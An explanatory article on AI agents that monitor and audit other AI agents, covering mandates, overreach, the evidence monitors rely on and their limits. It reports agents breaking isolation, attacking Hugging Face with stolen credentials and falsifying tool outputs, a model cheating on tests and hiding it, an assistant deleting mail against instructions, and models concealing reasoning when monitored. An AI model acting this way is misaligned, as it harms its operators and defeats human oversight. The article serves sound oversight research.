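# AI agents that monitor and audit other AI systems: the case for them, their authority and the risk of overreach

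## What is an oversight agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out using software tools, with little human supervision. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. An image classifier, which only makes predictions, has little agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday for its user has much more.

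Companies that run AI agents have begun to use other AI systems to watch them. An *oversight agent* is any AI system whose job is to watch, check or audit another AI system. The *primary agent* is the system being watched, which does the actual work. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the oversight agent and sets its task. The oversight agent's *mandate* sets out what it may look at, what it may do, and for what purpose. The mandate may be spread across a written instruction to the model, a set of access permissions and a company policy, which may not agree with one another.

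### An agent that pays and an agent that watches

A company that buys parts from a few hundred suppliers might use an AI agent to handle its invoices. The agent checks each invoice against the company's purchase order and the warehouse's receipt for the goods, which accountants call a three-way match. If all three documents agree, the agent pays the supplier; otherwise, it sets the invoice aside for the accounts department.

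A second AI agent watches the first. It may read the orders, invoices, warehouse receipts and the payment agent's *trace*, which is the time-ordered record of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. It may flag a payment and hold it until someone in accounts decides. Its mandate is only to stop the company from paying for things that it did not order or did not receive.

Researchers have analysed an arrangement close to that of the imaginary company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) works through the audit of a procurement agent that performs the same three-way match, but flags exceptions and drafts findings instead of paying anyone. The faults considered give a fair idea of what a second agent would have to look for: a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, a supplier's note whose text manipulates the agent into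 dropping an exception, and an employee's edits to the exception log after the fact. The exercise is hypothetical and did not involve a deployed agent.

### From record to action

An oversight system has four parts: the records it receives, the model or rule that judges them, the finding it produces, and the person or program that acts on the finding.

Suppose the company ordered 400 valves, the warehouse counted in 300, and the supplier billed for 400. The payment agent misses the shortfall and prepares to pay the full bill. The second agent receives the order, the invoice, the warehouse receipt and the trace, in which the payment agent has written that the quantities match. The second agent's check depends on those records. If the warehouse had never filed its receipt, the agent could not tell a short delivery from late paperwork.

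The oversight agent then judges what the agent has done. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes this judgement as a function. A "guard model" G, the research term for a model that judges an agent's behaviour, takes the agent's task x and its trajectory τ_t, meaning its run up to step t. It returns a result r_t, which indicates whether the execution is safe and may include guidance for the agent. The guard model needs the task because few actions are wrong in themselves. Paying for 400 valves, for example, is correct if 400 valves arrived. As the paper's title indicates, an agent can also take only safe actions and still leave an obligation unfulfilled. A payment agent would do this if it never set a doubtful invoice aside for the accounts team.

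An oversight agent's finding may be a yes or no, a score, or a sentence such as "payment covers 100 valves that the warehouse did not receive", with a pointer to the documents. The agent can also be wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real problem.

Someone or something then has to act on the finding. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a separate agent that monitors the messages other agents exchange. Its possible responses are typical of such designs. It can flag a message, clean it, block it or pass it to a human, and keep a record of the intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a suspicious activity until the organisation running the agent can confirm that the user approves, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. They add that users could be allowed to request human review of any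 step that impedes their agent. In the valve case, the second agent holds the payment and a clerk phones the warehouse. The company could instead have connected the second agent directly to its payment software, so that a flag cancels the payment without a clerk, which would give the same finding far more authority.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring, which is continuously observing a system against some benchmark, from intervention, which requires both recognising when action is needed and having the control to carry it out. The paper makes this distinction for human overseers, but it applies equally to software. An oversight agent may spot every short delivery but have no means of stopping a payment. It is worse if the agent can stop payments but has a poor grasp of when to do so.

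### Monitors, audit agents, filters and human auditors

Oversight agents differ in when they work. A *monitor* watches a primary agent while it acts. An *audit agent*, or auditor, reviews the records afterwards or tests a model directly. The second agent in the invoice company is a monitor, since it sees each payment before the money leaves. If the company instead ran the same model at the end of the month on all of that month's payments, it would be an audit agent. It could no longer stop a payment, but it could compare thousands of them and notice a supplier who always delivers slightly less than ordered. It could also give the payment agent fake invoices in a test environment and see which ones that agent pays.

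Monitors and audit agents need different information. A monitor has to decide on the spot, so Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring is best suited to clear rules, such as limits on an agent's tools and spending or a ban on leaking sensitive information. Real-time monitoring also requires no stored logs. They compare it to moderation on a messaging service, where a filter can delete a harmful message without anyone keeping the chat. An audit agent reviews past conduct, so anyone who wants an audit must accept that someone will store records of that conduct.

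The field uses these terms more loosely. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a "monitoring system" in which a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the tool use and internal reasoning of OpenAI's own coding agents and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. It reviews sessions after they end, so by timing it is an audit agent.

A fixed rule-based filter does some of a monitor's work without AI. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes one that intercepts each tool call an agent proposes and checks the call, its accompanying data and the agent's plan. The filter then passes the call, blocks it or sends back a correction, such as a note that a required user ID is missing. The agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of times. The invoice company might have a filter that refuses any invoice number it has already paid. Such a rule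 gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it, but it will let through the same bill under a new number because it checks only the number.

Many designs combine a language model with deterministic checks. In *GuardAgent* (2024), a language model reasons about what a guardrail requires, and executable checks then test the agent's behaviour. In the most thorough technical set-up that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider, an outside firm uses a different vendor's model for the open-ended part of the audit and a deterministic rule engine for the three-way match. This division seems sensible because comparing numbers doesn't require a language model.

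A human auditor can use any of these tools, but only a person can answer for the conclusion, however accurate the tools become. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, AI systems may produce hypotheses and evidence, but a named human signs the opinion and has the authority to withhold it. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor and intervene, and they classify software as "oversight technology", an optional aid. By that definition, the clerk who decides about held payments at the invoice company performs oversight, and the second agent assists. This description fits less well if the clerk sees only the payments the agent held and releases nearly all of them with a click. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements like this, which make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

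### Overreach, and how it differs from a mistake

*Overreach* means that an oversight agent goes beyond its mandate in what it examines, what it does or the purpose it acts for.

An oversight agent overreaches in scope when it examines material outside its mandate. Suppose the second agent flags a run of odd invoices from one supplier and then opens the purchasing manager's mailbox to see whether she knows the supplier's owner. Its mandate covers orders, invoices, receipts and the payment agent's trace, but not staff mail.

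Overreach in power means taking actions the agent isn't authorized to take. The second agent is allowed to hold a payment until the accounts department decides. If it cancels the payment, removes the supplier from the approved list or shuts down the payment agent, it has exceeded its powers, even if it looked only at permitted files.

Overreach in purpose is harder to see. Suppose the second agent holds more and more invoices in the last week of each month, always over a trivial mismatch, and the company's cash balance looks healthier as a result. The agent stays within its permissions to read data and hold payments, but nobody asked it to manage cash. It now serves an *unspecified objective*, an aim that it pursues, or imposes on the primary agent, without its operator having set it. A primary agent that adjusts its payment plans after every hold may begin to delay month-end invoices itself,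 and so adopt the same aim.

A plain mistake stays inside all three limits. For example, the second agent misreads 300 on a scanned receipt as 800 and holds a correct payment until a clerk releases it the next morning. The agent had permission to read the receipt and hold the payment, and it was doing the job the company gave it.

We can test whether an agent exceeded its scope or power by asking whether its act would have been proper if its finding were right. If the receipt really had said 800, the hold would have been proper, so the agent made a mistake but did not overreach. But even if the mailbox does contain evidence of a kickback, nobody authorised the agent to read it. A more accurate model would misread fewer receipts, but greater accuracy would not stop it from reading mail without authorisation.

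The test fails when applied to an agent's purpose. Each month-end hold may be based on a genuine mismatch, and each is in order when viewed alone. A hidden aim would show only in the pattern of holds, which could also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps suppliers rush their paperwork at the end of the month and make more errors. To find the cause, an operator has to compare many decisions and the reasons recorded for them, and may still be unsure whether it is a hidden aim or a statistical quirk.

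Two related cases are easy to confuse with overreach. One is a gap between an agent's mandate and its access rights. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, also sets internal-control rules for federal agencies. The 2024 draft of its *Federal Internal Control Standards* gives, as one example of a common control, the rule that only people acting within the scope of their authority authorise and execute transactions. Managers convey that authority partly through the permissions they attach to a person's login, but logins often permit more than the person is authorised to do. If the invoice company gave its second agent an administrator's account to save time, the agent could open every mailbox, even though its mandate covers none of them.

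The other case is a bad mandate. If the company had told the agent to read staff mail, the search would not have been overreach. It might have been unlawful, but any complaint would be against the company. Chan and colleagues also worry that governments or the firms that run agents could use records of agent activity for unjustified surveillance, and they would limit each party's access to the minimum it needs for a legitimate objective.

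### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is separation of duties, the accounting rule that no one person should control a transaction from beginning to end. Under the University of Missouri System's finance policy, nobody should be able to start, approve and check the same action. Banks use a version called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a payment and another confirms it. The invoice company's two agents copy that arrangement, but unlike two employees, they may run on the same underlying model.

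The split between monitors and audit agents also has a precedent in accounting, which distinguishes preventive controls, which stop a bad payment, from detective controls, which find it later. A monitor that can hold payments is a preventive control, and an audit agent that reads last month's records is a detective one. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the final version of the draft, emphasises putting preventive controls first.

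The second source is software engineering. Engineers took the word *observability* from control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán used it for how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. They applied it to the logs and traces that help them find out why a service failed. For AI agents, observability means how well outsiders can tell from a system's records what it did and why.

In early 2024, Chan and colleagues raised related concerns about the governance of AI agents. They defined "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and proposed three ways to increase it: identifiers that show when an agent is part of an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They expected the monitoring to be automated because of the speed and scale at which agents work. A few months later, *GuardAgent* described its system as the first work on "agent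 guarding agents".

The commercial name is "guardian agent", which IT Brew (2026) credits the analyst firm Gartner with coining. A Gartner press release (2025) divided guardian agents into three types. Reviewers check AI-generated content, monitors track actions so that a human or an AI can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions while the system runs. (Gartner uses "monitor" more narrowly than the definition above, which also covers protectors.) Gartner issued a market guide to the category in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) quotes its definition, under which guardian agents "supervise AI agents" and help keep their actions within goals and boundaries.

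The guardian agent remains a loosely defined marketing category. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* defines guardian agents as "AI designed to monitor other AI", but gives the example of parents using one to check that a newly licensed teenager has arrived safely, where there is no other AI to monitor. According to IT Brew, Gartner estimates that businesses spend less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardians and expects that share to reach 5–7% by 2028. In its market guide, Gartner warns that without independent safeguards, supervisory agents could introduce new errors and vulnerabilities. It says companies should monitor the guardians in real time and keep unalterable, timestamped logs of what they do.

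## Why set a separate AI to watch another?

There are four arguments for oversight agents. The first is that people cannot read everything that primary agents produce, and the second is that serious harm can happen before anyone looks. The third is that an agent should not certify its own work, and the fourth is that an AI can read every run, while people could only read a sample. A company might accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and some of them support a separate check but not necessarily one done by an AI.

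### More than people can read

Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, argues that nobody can manually review every line of code an agent writes or every call it makes to other software. Apollo has an interest in that claim because it sells a monitor called Watcher, and the claim isn't true of every company. A firm whose agent handles thirty invoices a day could have a clerk read the full record of its work.

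The argument gets stronger as agents do more. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. More of the agent activity that no one reviews can therefore do damage. The best-documented attempt to read records of this activity at scale is an investigation from the summer of 2026, in which people used AI to audit AI.

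### An audit of 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Two staff members of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then investigated how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent run, including the agent's raw written reasoning. It also gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which came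 to more than 70,000 separate messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as about 10,000 novels. Three people each reading a novel a day would need nine years to read that much.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These "analysis agents" were audit agents, since they read the records after the event. They made twelve sweeps through all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. The model took one stretch of transcript at a time, listed matching entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, followed some of them back into the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read what they could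 of these write-ups and spot-checked the claims. They estimate the whole investigation used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI supplied free.

Some of the analysis agents' work held up well, mostly where the investigators had something to check it against. The transcripts did not record when individual actions took place, so the agents helped build a method to estimate those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from neighbouring ones, in about 139,000 cases. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

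There is no such test for a summary of what an agent did and why, and the analysis agents did worse on these summaries. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent asked to look for anything interesting returned some good examples, but also many claims that did not hold up when checked. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and had the main findings buried in them, so the people checking them had to take a lot on trust.

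Besides random slips, the investigators found a systematic bias. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a label that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not spell out that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which meant approval from the other agents on the message board.

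Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analysis agent meant to mislead them. But they worry that the anecdotes in their report give too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning or make their coordination look more impressive than it was.

The investigators also expect that they missed some errors. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lied in some of its analysis; they noticed no lies, but are not confident that they would have. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, which raises the question of whether an auditor built on the same model can be independent. The transcripts may also be less reliable than they look. At least 96 of them contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. These were all in small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

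Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Greenblatt says the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but that the field still has no good approach to overseeing AI "swarms". Albergotti concludes more harshly that countering AI with more AI was tested in the real world and fell short.

That is a fair verdict on reliability. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors. But they did not have the time, and they say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI. For most operators too, if an unreliable AI doesn't read the trace, nobody will. The volume argument therefore still holds in the limited sense that an unreliable reader is better than none, provided that the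 operator doesn't take a report of no problems as proof that there were none.

### Reading everything instead of a sample

A company could review much less material by sampling, as financial auditors do, but a partial record can hide important activity. On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Most of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts were not in the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool outputs until the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts.

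That first set came from a search for known warning signs, but a random sample would have been better for some questions. Suppose an auditor reads 130 of 1,300 transcripts, chosen at random. If 96 of the 1,300 contain a certain fault, the auditor can expect to find nine or ten of them and will almost never miss them all. If only three contain it, each has a 90% chance of being left out, and the auditor will miss all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Sampling is therefore an efficient way to measure common faults, but the case for reading every transcript depends on rare faults serious enough that a single one matters.

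But an AI may open every transcript and still miss deception in them. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool outputs, which the investigators discovered only in follow-up work. They then ran a sweep specifically for tampering, which still missed the falsification by the agent that had founded the message board.

The writer Robin Sloan (2026) offers a partial explanation in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*. He points out that a model answers the questions it is given about a pile of documents, while a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. The investigation mostly supports his point, although a sweep for deleted messages found a communication channel that the sweep for hidden communication had missed. Full coverage also produces reports that people have to read, and for three of the twelve sweeps the investigators ran out of time to use much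 of the final analysis.

### An agent should not certify its own work

Separation of duties is the oldest of the four arguments, and recent evidence suggests that it is a fairly strong one for AI agents. If the payment agent in the invoice company reports that the quantities match, that report is a weak check on the agent's own arithmetic, and a weaker one if the agent has learned to make its work look finished.

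METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the test set-up, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR wanted to estimate how long a task the model can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. An evaluator who accepted the model's results at face value would have reported the higher figure.

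Agents also seem unlikely to report one another unless someone assigns them to do it. One of the twelve sweeps searched for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. Between three and six agents briefly considered it, but none did. One reasoned that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one, and some posted their concerns on the message board. A clear reporting channel might have helped, and it would cost far less than a second AI. Still, an operator would be unwise to rely on primary agents to report problems.

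Separation of duties doesn't require the checker to be an AI. A clerk or a short program that compares two numbers is also separate from the payment agent. An oversight agent is needed only when there is too much work for the clerk and it is too varied for the program.

### Harm before review

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, when it began mass-deleting messages in her inbox, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She used her phone to order it to stop, but that did not work, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it (Krebs on Security, *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts*, 2026).

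Yue noticed the problem at once, even though people cite cases like this to show that agents outpace human review. She had no working way to stop the agent, and a monitor with no power over it couldn't have stopped it either. A fixed limit on deletions per minute would have saved most of her mail without any AI.

The case for a monitor is stronger when no one is watching the agent. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A monitor that recognised the exposure could have cut those two hours to seconds. Apollo Research says in *Watcher is now self-serve* that its product scores every action in real time and blocks dangerous ones before they run. The Hugging Face investigation offers no evidence for or against such monitoring, because it began more than two weeks after the attack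 and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

The argument from speed also leads to giving an oversight agent the most authority. A monitor that has to wait for a person loses most of its advantage over a human monitor, so anyone who wants it for its speed will be tempted to let it stop actions without human approval.

### Logs, network traffic and access limits

Simon Willison, a technology blogger, would rather not depend on AI watchers. He warns in Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* that a malicious agent might try to fool an AI it suspects of watching it. He prefers detailed logs of what an agent does, which people can process with ordinary tools. He also blames much of what went wrong at the AI companies on poor basic security, and thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its agents' network traffic closely enough.

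Network monitoring records which machines an agent contacts and how much data moves between them, regardless of what the agent has written about its intentions. If a test environment should never contact Hugging Face, flagging a connection to it as suspicious doesn't require a language model.

Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, has a similar view. He says little of this is new to people in security, and Inc. Russia reports that he thinks companies should govern agents by the same access-control principles as ordinary users. The invoice company would then give its payment agent a login that can access only orders, receipts and the payment system, and limit the size of each payment.

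The Hugging Face incident lends some support to sceptics of AI monitors. The agents set up their message board on an internal store of software packages that did not keep its users' activity apart. They could write to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install software. Isolating users from one another would have closed that route without anyone having to judge an agent's motives. The essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known control methods would have prevented the incident. It disagrees with them about the future, arguing that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and will need steady investment as the agents become more capable.

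Ordinary tools produced some of the best results in the investigation. OpenAI found the nearly complete set of transcripts with a plain text search for the message board's address. But a simple tool doesn't guarantee a complete record. The earlier set, which covered 30% of the activity, came from a search for a list of intrusion signs that included the same address.

Defenders of AI monitors reply that rules can't judge intent or context. Apollo Research's *Watcher* gives the example of "git push", a command that sends code to a shared repository. The company says lists of allowed and forbidden commands help, but whether this command is dangerous depends on what the agent is pushing and where.

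The example is weaker than it looks, because a rule can check the destination and pattern-matching scanners can find many passwords in the code. But a rule can't easily determine whether a change does what its description claims. The investigators met the same limit when they sorted the board's messages with text patterns. A search for automated reports about the scorer returned 351 entries, most of them probably false hits, and many messages were hard to understand without knowing what the agent that wrote them had been doing. To sort messages by purpose, the investigators used a model that could process the surrounding transcript. But the analysis agents also misjudged context when they assessed the malicious change with the harmless label. A flat ban on using credentials that nobody had issued to the agent would have ruled out that change regardless of its label.

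Srikumar and Nguyen reply more broadly that constraints assume you can predict failures, and that monitoring exists to catch the unpredicted ones. This underrates access limits, which also contain failures nobody foresaw. An agent with no route to the mail server cannot leak mail by any method. The reply works better for powers an agent needs to do its job. The payment agent has to be able to pay suppliers, and no limit on its access can stop it from paying the wrong one within the ceiling, so something has to check the payments.

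That is a reason to use limits first and AI monitors for what the limits don't cover. Apollo and Tailscale apparently consider the two compatible, since Apollo announced a partnership with Tailscale when it introduced Watcher.

### What monitoring costs

An oversight agent needs records, and keeping and processing them costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive. The bank might also lack some of the data, because several companies run parts of the process and do not share what they record.

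Live checking takes extra computing power. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for policy violations as the model produces it, at first added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier analysis for the small share that the light check flags. Watcher similarly runs a quick general check first, then uses a stronger or more specialised monitor for whatever looks suspicious.

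If the light check adds a fraction *c* to the cost of running the model, the full check adds *C*, and a share *p* of traffic goes on to the full check, the average overhead is *c* + *pC*. If the full check still adds 23%, the system can send it at most about 4% of traffic to keep the total at 1%, even if the light check is free. Anything the light check misses in the other 96% stays missed. A company that advertises AI review of every action may therefore review very few of them thoroughly. The classifiers also judge a model's text, and checking a long agent run, where the meaning of one step can depend on another hours earlier, may well cost more.

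At the other extreme, repeated analysis of a serious incident cost $400,000 for 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. Few companies would pay that much for routine work.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, where analysts watch for intrusions, experience burnout. These analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. At the bank, a reviewer would need to handle alerts quickly and also know enough about banking to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory. How much an oversight agent adds to this work depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

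Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies base their spending on monitoring on risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less watching than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They complain that engineering budgets now decide what companies monitor, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the cost of the sensors. They also recommend keeping only meaningful logs, and point to network security, where companies learned to record as little as one data packet in a thousand. But if companies record only part of an agent's trace, an auditor who later needs a missing step cannot recover it.

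## What records does an oversight agent work from?

Which steps are worth recording depends on what each kind of record can show. Suppose the payment agent has paid for 400 valves when only 300 arrived. An oversight agent could examine the payment, the agent's tool calls, the logs of the machines it used, its written reasoning, or the activity inside the model while it worked. These records are useful for answering different questions, and different people could have altered them.

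### Outputs, tool calls and system logs

Final outputs are the easiest records to check. Comparing the payment with the warehouse receipt reveals the 100 missing valves, but not why the agent paid for them. It may have misread the receipt, never received it, or followed an instruction that the supplier had planted in the invoice. Some outputs, such as a month-end note that every invoice matched, are also the agent's own account of its work, so the agent determines what they include.

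Records of tool calls help narrow down the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer support agent that looks up a user's order history before giving advice. When a limit on lookups blocks it, the agent gives generic advice instead. Anyone who read only the advice might blame the agent's judgement, but the failed lookup in the log points to the tool. The paper therefore recommends that investigators have access to the agent's activity logs, information about its tools and documentation of the whole system. Public incident databases rarely help, because contributions are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

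In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on how all this evidence might deteriorate. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. The report treats monitoring an agent's actions alone as a minimum, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. An agent that pays a plausible invoice, unlike one that deletes a mailbox, does nothing obviously incriminating.

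Agents have already falsified records of their own activity, as the Hugging Face transcripts show, so it helps if another machine keeps a record too. The company's firewall records the payment agent's connections, and the bank records its transfers. An interpretability researcher's post, *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, describes an AISI test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to influence its maintainer, and then tried to hide its actions. Standard security monitoring caught the agent. But these logs contain little about the meaning of the events they record. The bank's record shows that the money for 400 valves left the account, but not whether the valves arrived.

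### Written reasoning

Most current models write out intermediate steps before they act, in text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. It is the only one of these records where an agent might state its reasons in plain language. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyberattacks, the model's reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits of its task before it went beyond them. An auditor with only the tool calls could not have told whether the model had recognised those limits or misunderstood them.

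*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, called models' written reasoning a "unique opportunity" for safety and warned that it might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, supports the first claim. It found that monitors that read the reasoning outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It also found that leading models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

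The warning has also held up. OpenAI measures how often a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. A model that can't do this will struggle to disguise its thinking. The results looked reassuring in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on long passages of reasoning. Its predecessor GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

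By September this reassurance had largely gone. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra succeeded in controlling its reasoning 60.9% of the time on shorter passages, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March figure isn't directly comparable, because control gets harder as the reasoning gets longer. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

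OpenAI also found that Astra drew about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may behave better, but the count can't establish that if the flags depended on what a monitor could find in the reasoning, because a model that reveals less would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

AISI's own assessment has also become gloomier. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* said that existing techniques largely work for today's systems but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. Taylor, its lead author, wrote in a personal capacity that AIs that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught. In December, UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defined monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.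 It warned that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that AISI had tracked the properties underlying monitorability in its tests of unreleased models since May, and that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Training is one reason a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable record. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. *Loss of Oversight* therefore recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile evidence out of training, so that it remains an independent check. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less categorical. It accepts that developers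 may decide to train the reasoning directly if this improves safety in other ways, even if the reasoning becomes somewhat harder to monitor.

Developers could also build models that do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies report, with outside verification, how much step-by-step computation their most capable models can do without writing it down. Interviews with employees and a whistleblowing channel could be enough to verify the reports without showing outsiders the designs.

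Auditors can still use incriminating reasoning as evidence, but innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of innocence than before. Suppose that agents that knowingly break a rule reveal it in their reasoning nine times out of ten, and that honest agents never look guilty. Clean reasoning then cuts the odds of a knowing violation by 90%. If guilty agents reveal it only four times out of ten, clean reasoning cuts the odds by only 40%.

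### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise patterns in them, such as one that tends to accompany deception. Because a probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, it could help where written reasoning fails.

OpenAI already uses probes for screening. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system, announced in October 2026, in which probes flag any activity that looks suspicious, even if this causes some false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this stage for further review, which should help it estimate how much the probes miss. But transcripts from its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and its internal coding agents skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer.

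*Loss of Oversight* calls such methods a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. A probe produces a score, which gives an accused agent's operator little to check. Researchers are still trying to measure how much the patterns that probes rely on change with further training. Only whoever runs the model can record its activations, so if the invoice company rents its model from a provider, it depends on the provider to share this evidence and has to take it on trust.

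### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 by who could alter them without detection. (They grade an audit separately on who controls the auditor and on how much technology it shares with the system under audit.) Applied to the invoice company, the grades look like this:

| Grade | Kind of record | Example at the invoice company | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
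|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | A month-end note that all invoices matched | The payment agent itself |
| 1 | Provider logs | Tool calls that the provider's servers record automatically | An administrator with access to the servers, or the provider |
| 2 | Signed logs with an outside witness | The same log, with a digital fingerprint lodged elsewhere | The provider, by inventing an entry before lodging the fingerprint |
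| 3 | Records made in attested hardware | A log from a payment agent that runs in a protected part of a processor | Someone who can compromise the hardware |

Grade 2 uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the text. Software hashes each log entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one fingerprint covers the whole log. An outside witness keeps that fingerprint. If an employee later deletes the entry for a suspicious invoice, the log's fingerprint no longer matches the witness's copy.

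The witness can't verify whether an entry was true when it arrived. Grade 3 addresses this by running the agent in an *enclave*, a protected area of a processor that issues a signed statement of which code and configuration it is running. The agent's signing key is tied to that statement, so a valid signature shows that the entry came from that code, but not that the code behaved well.

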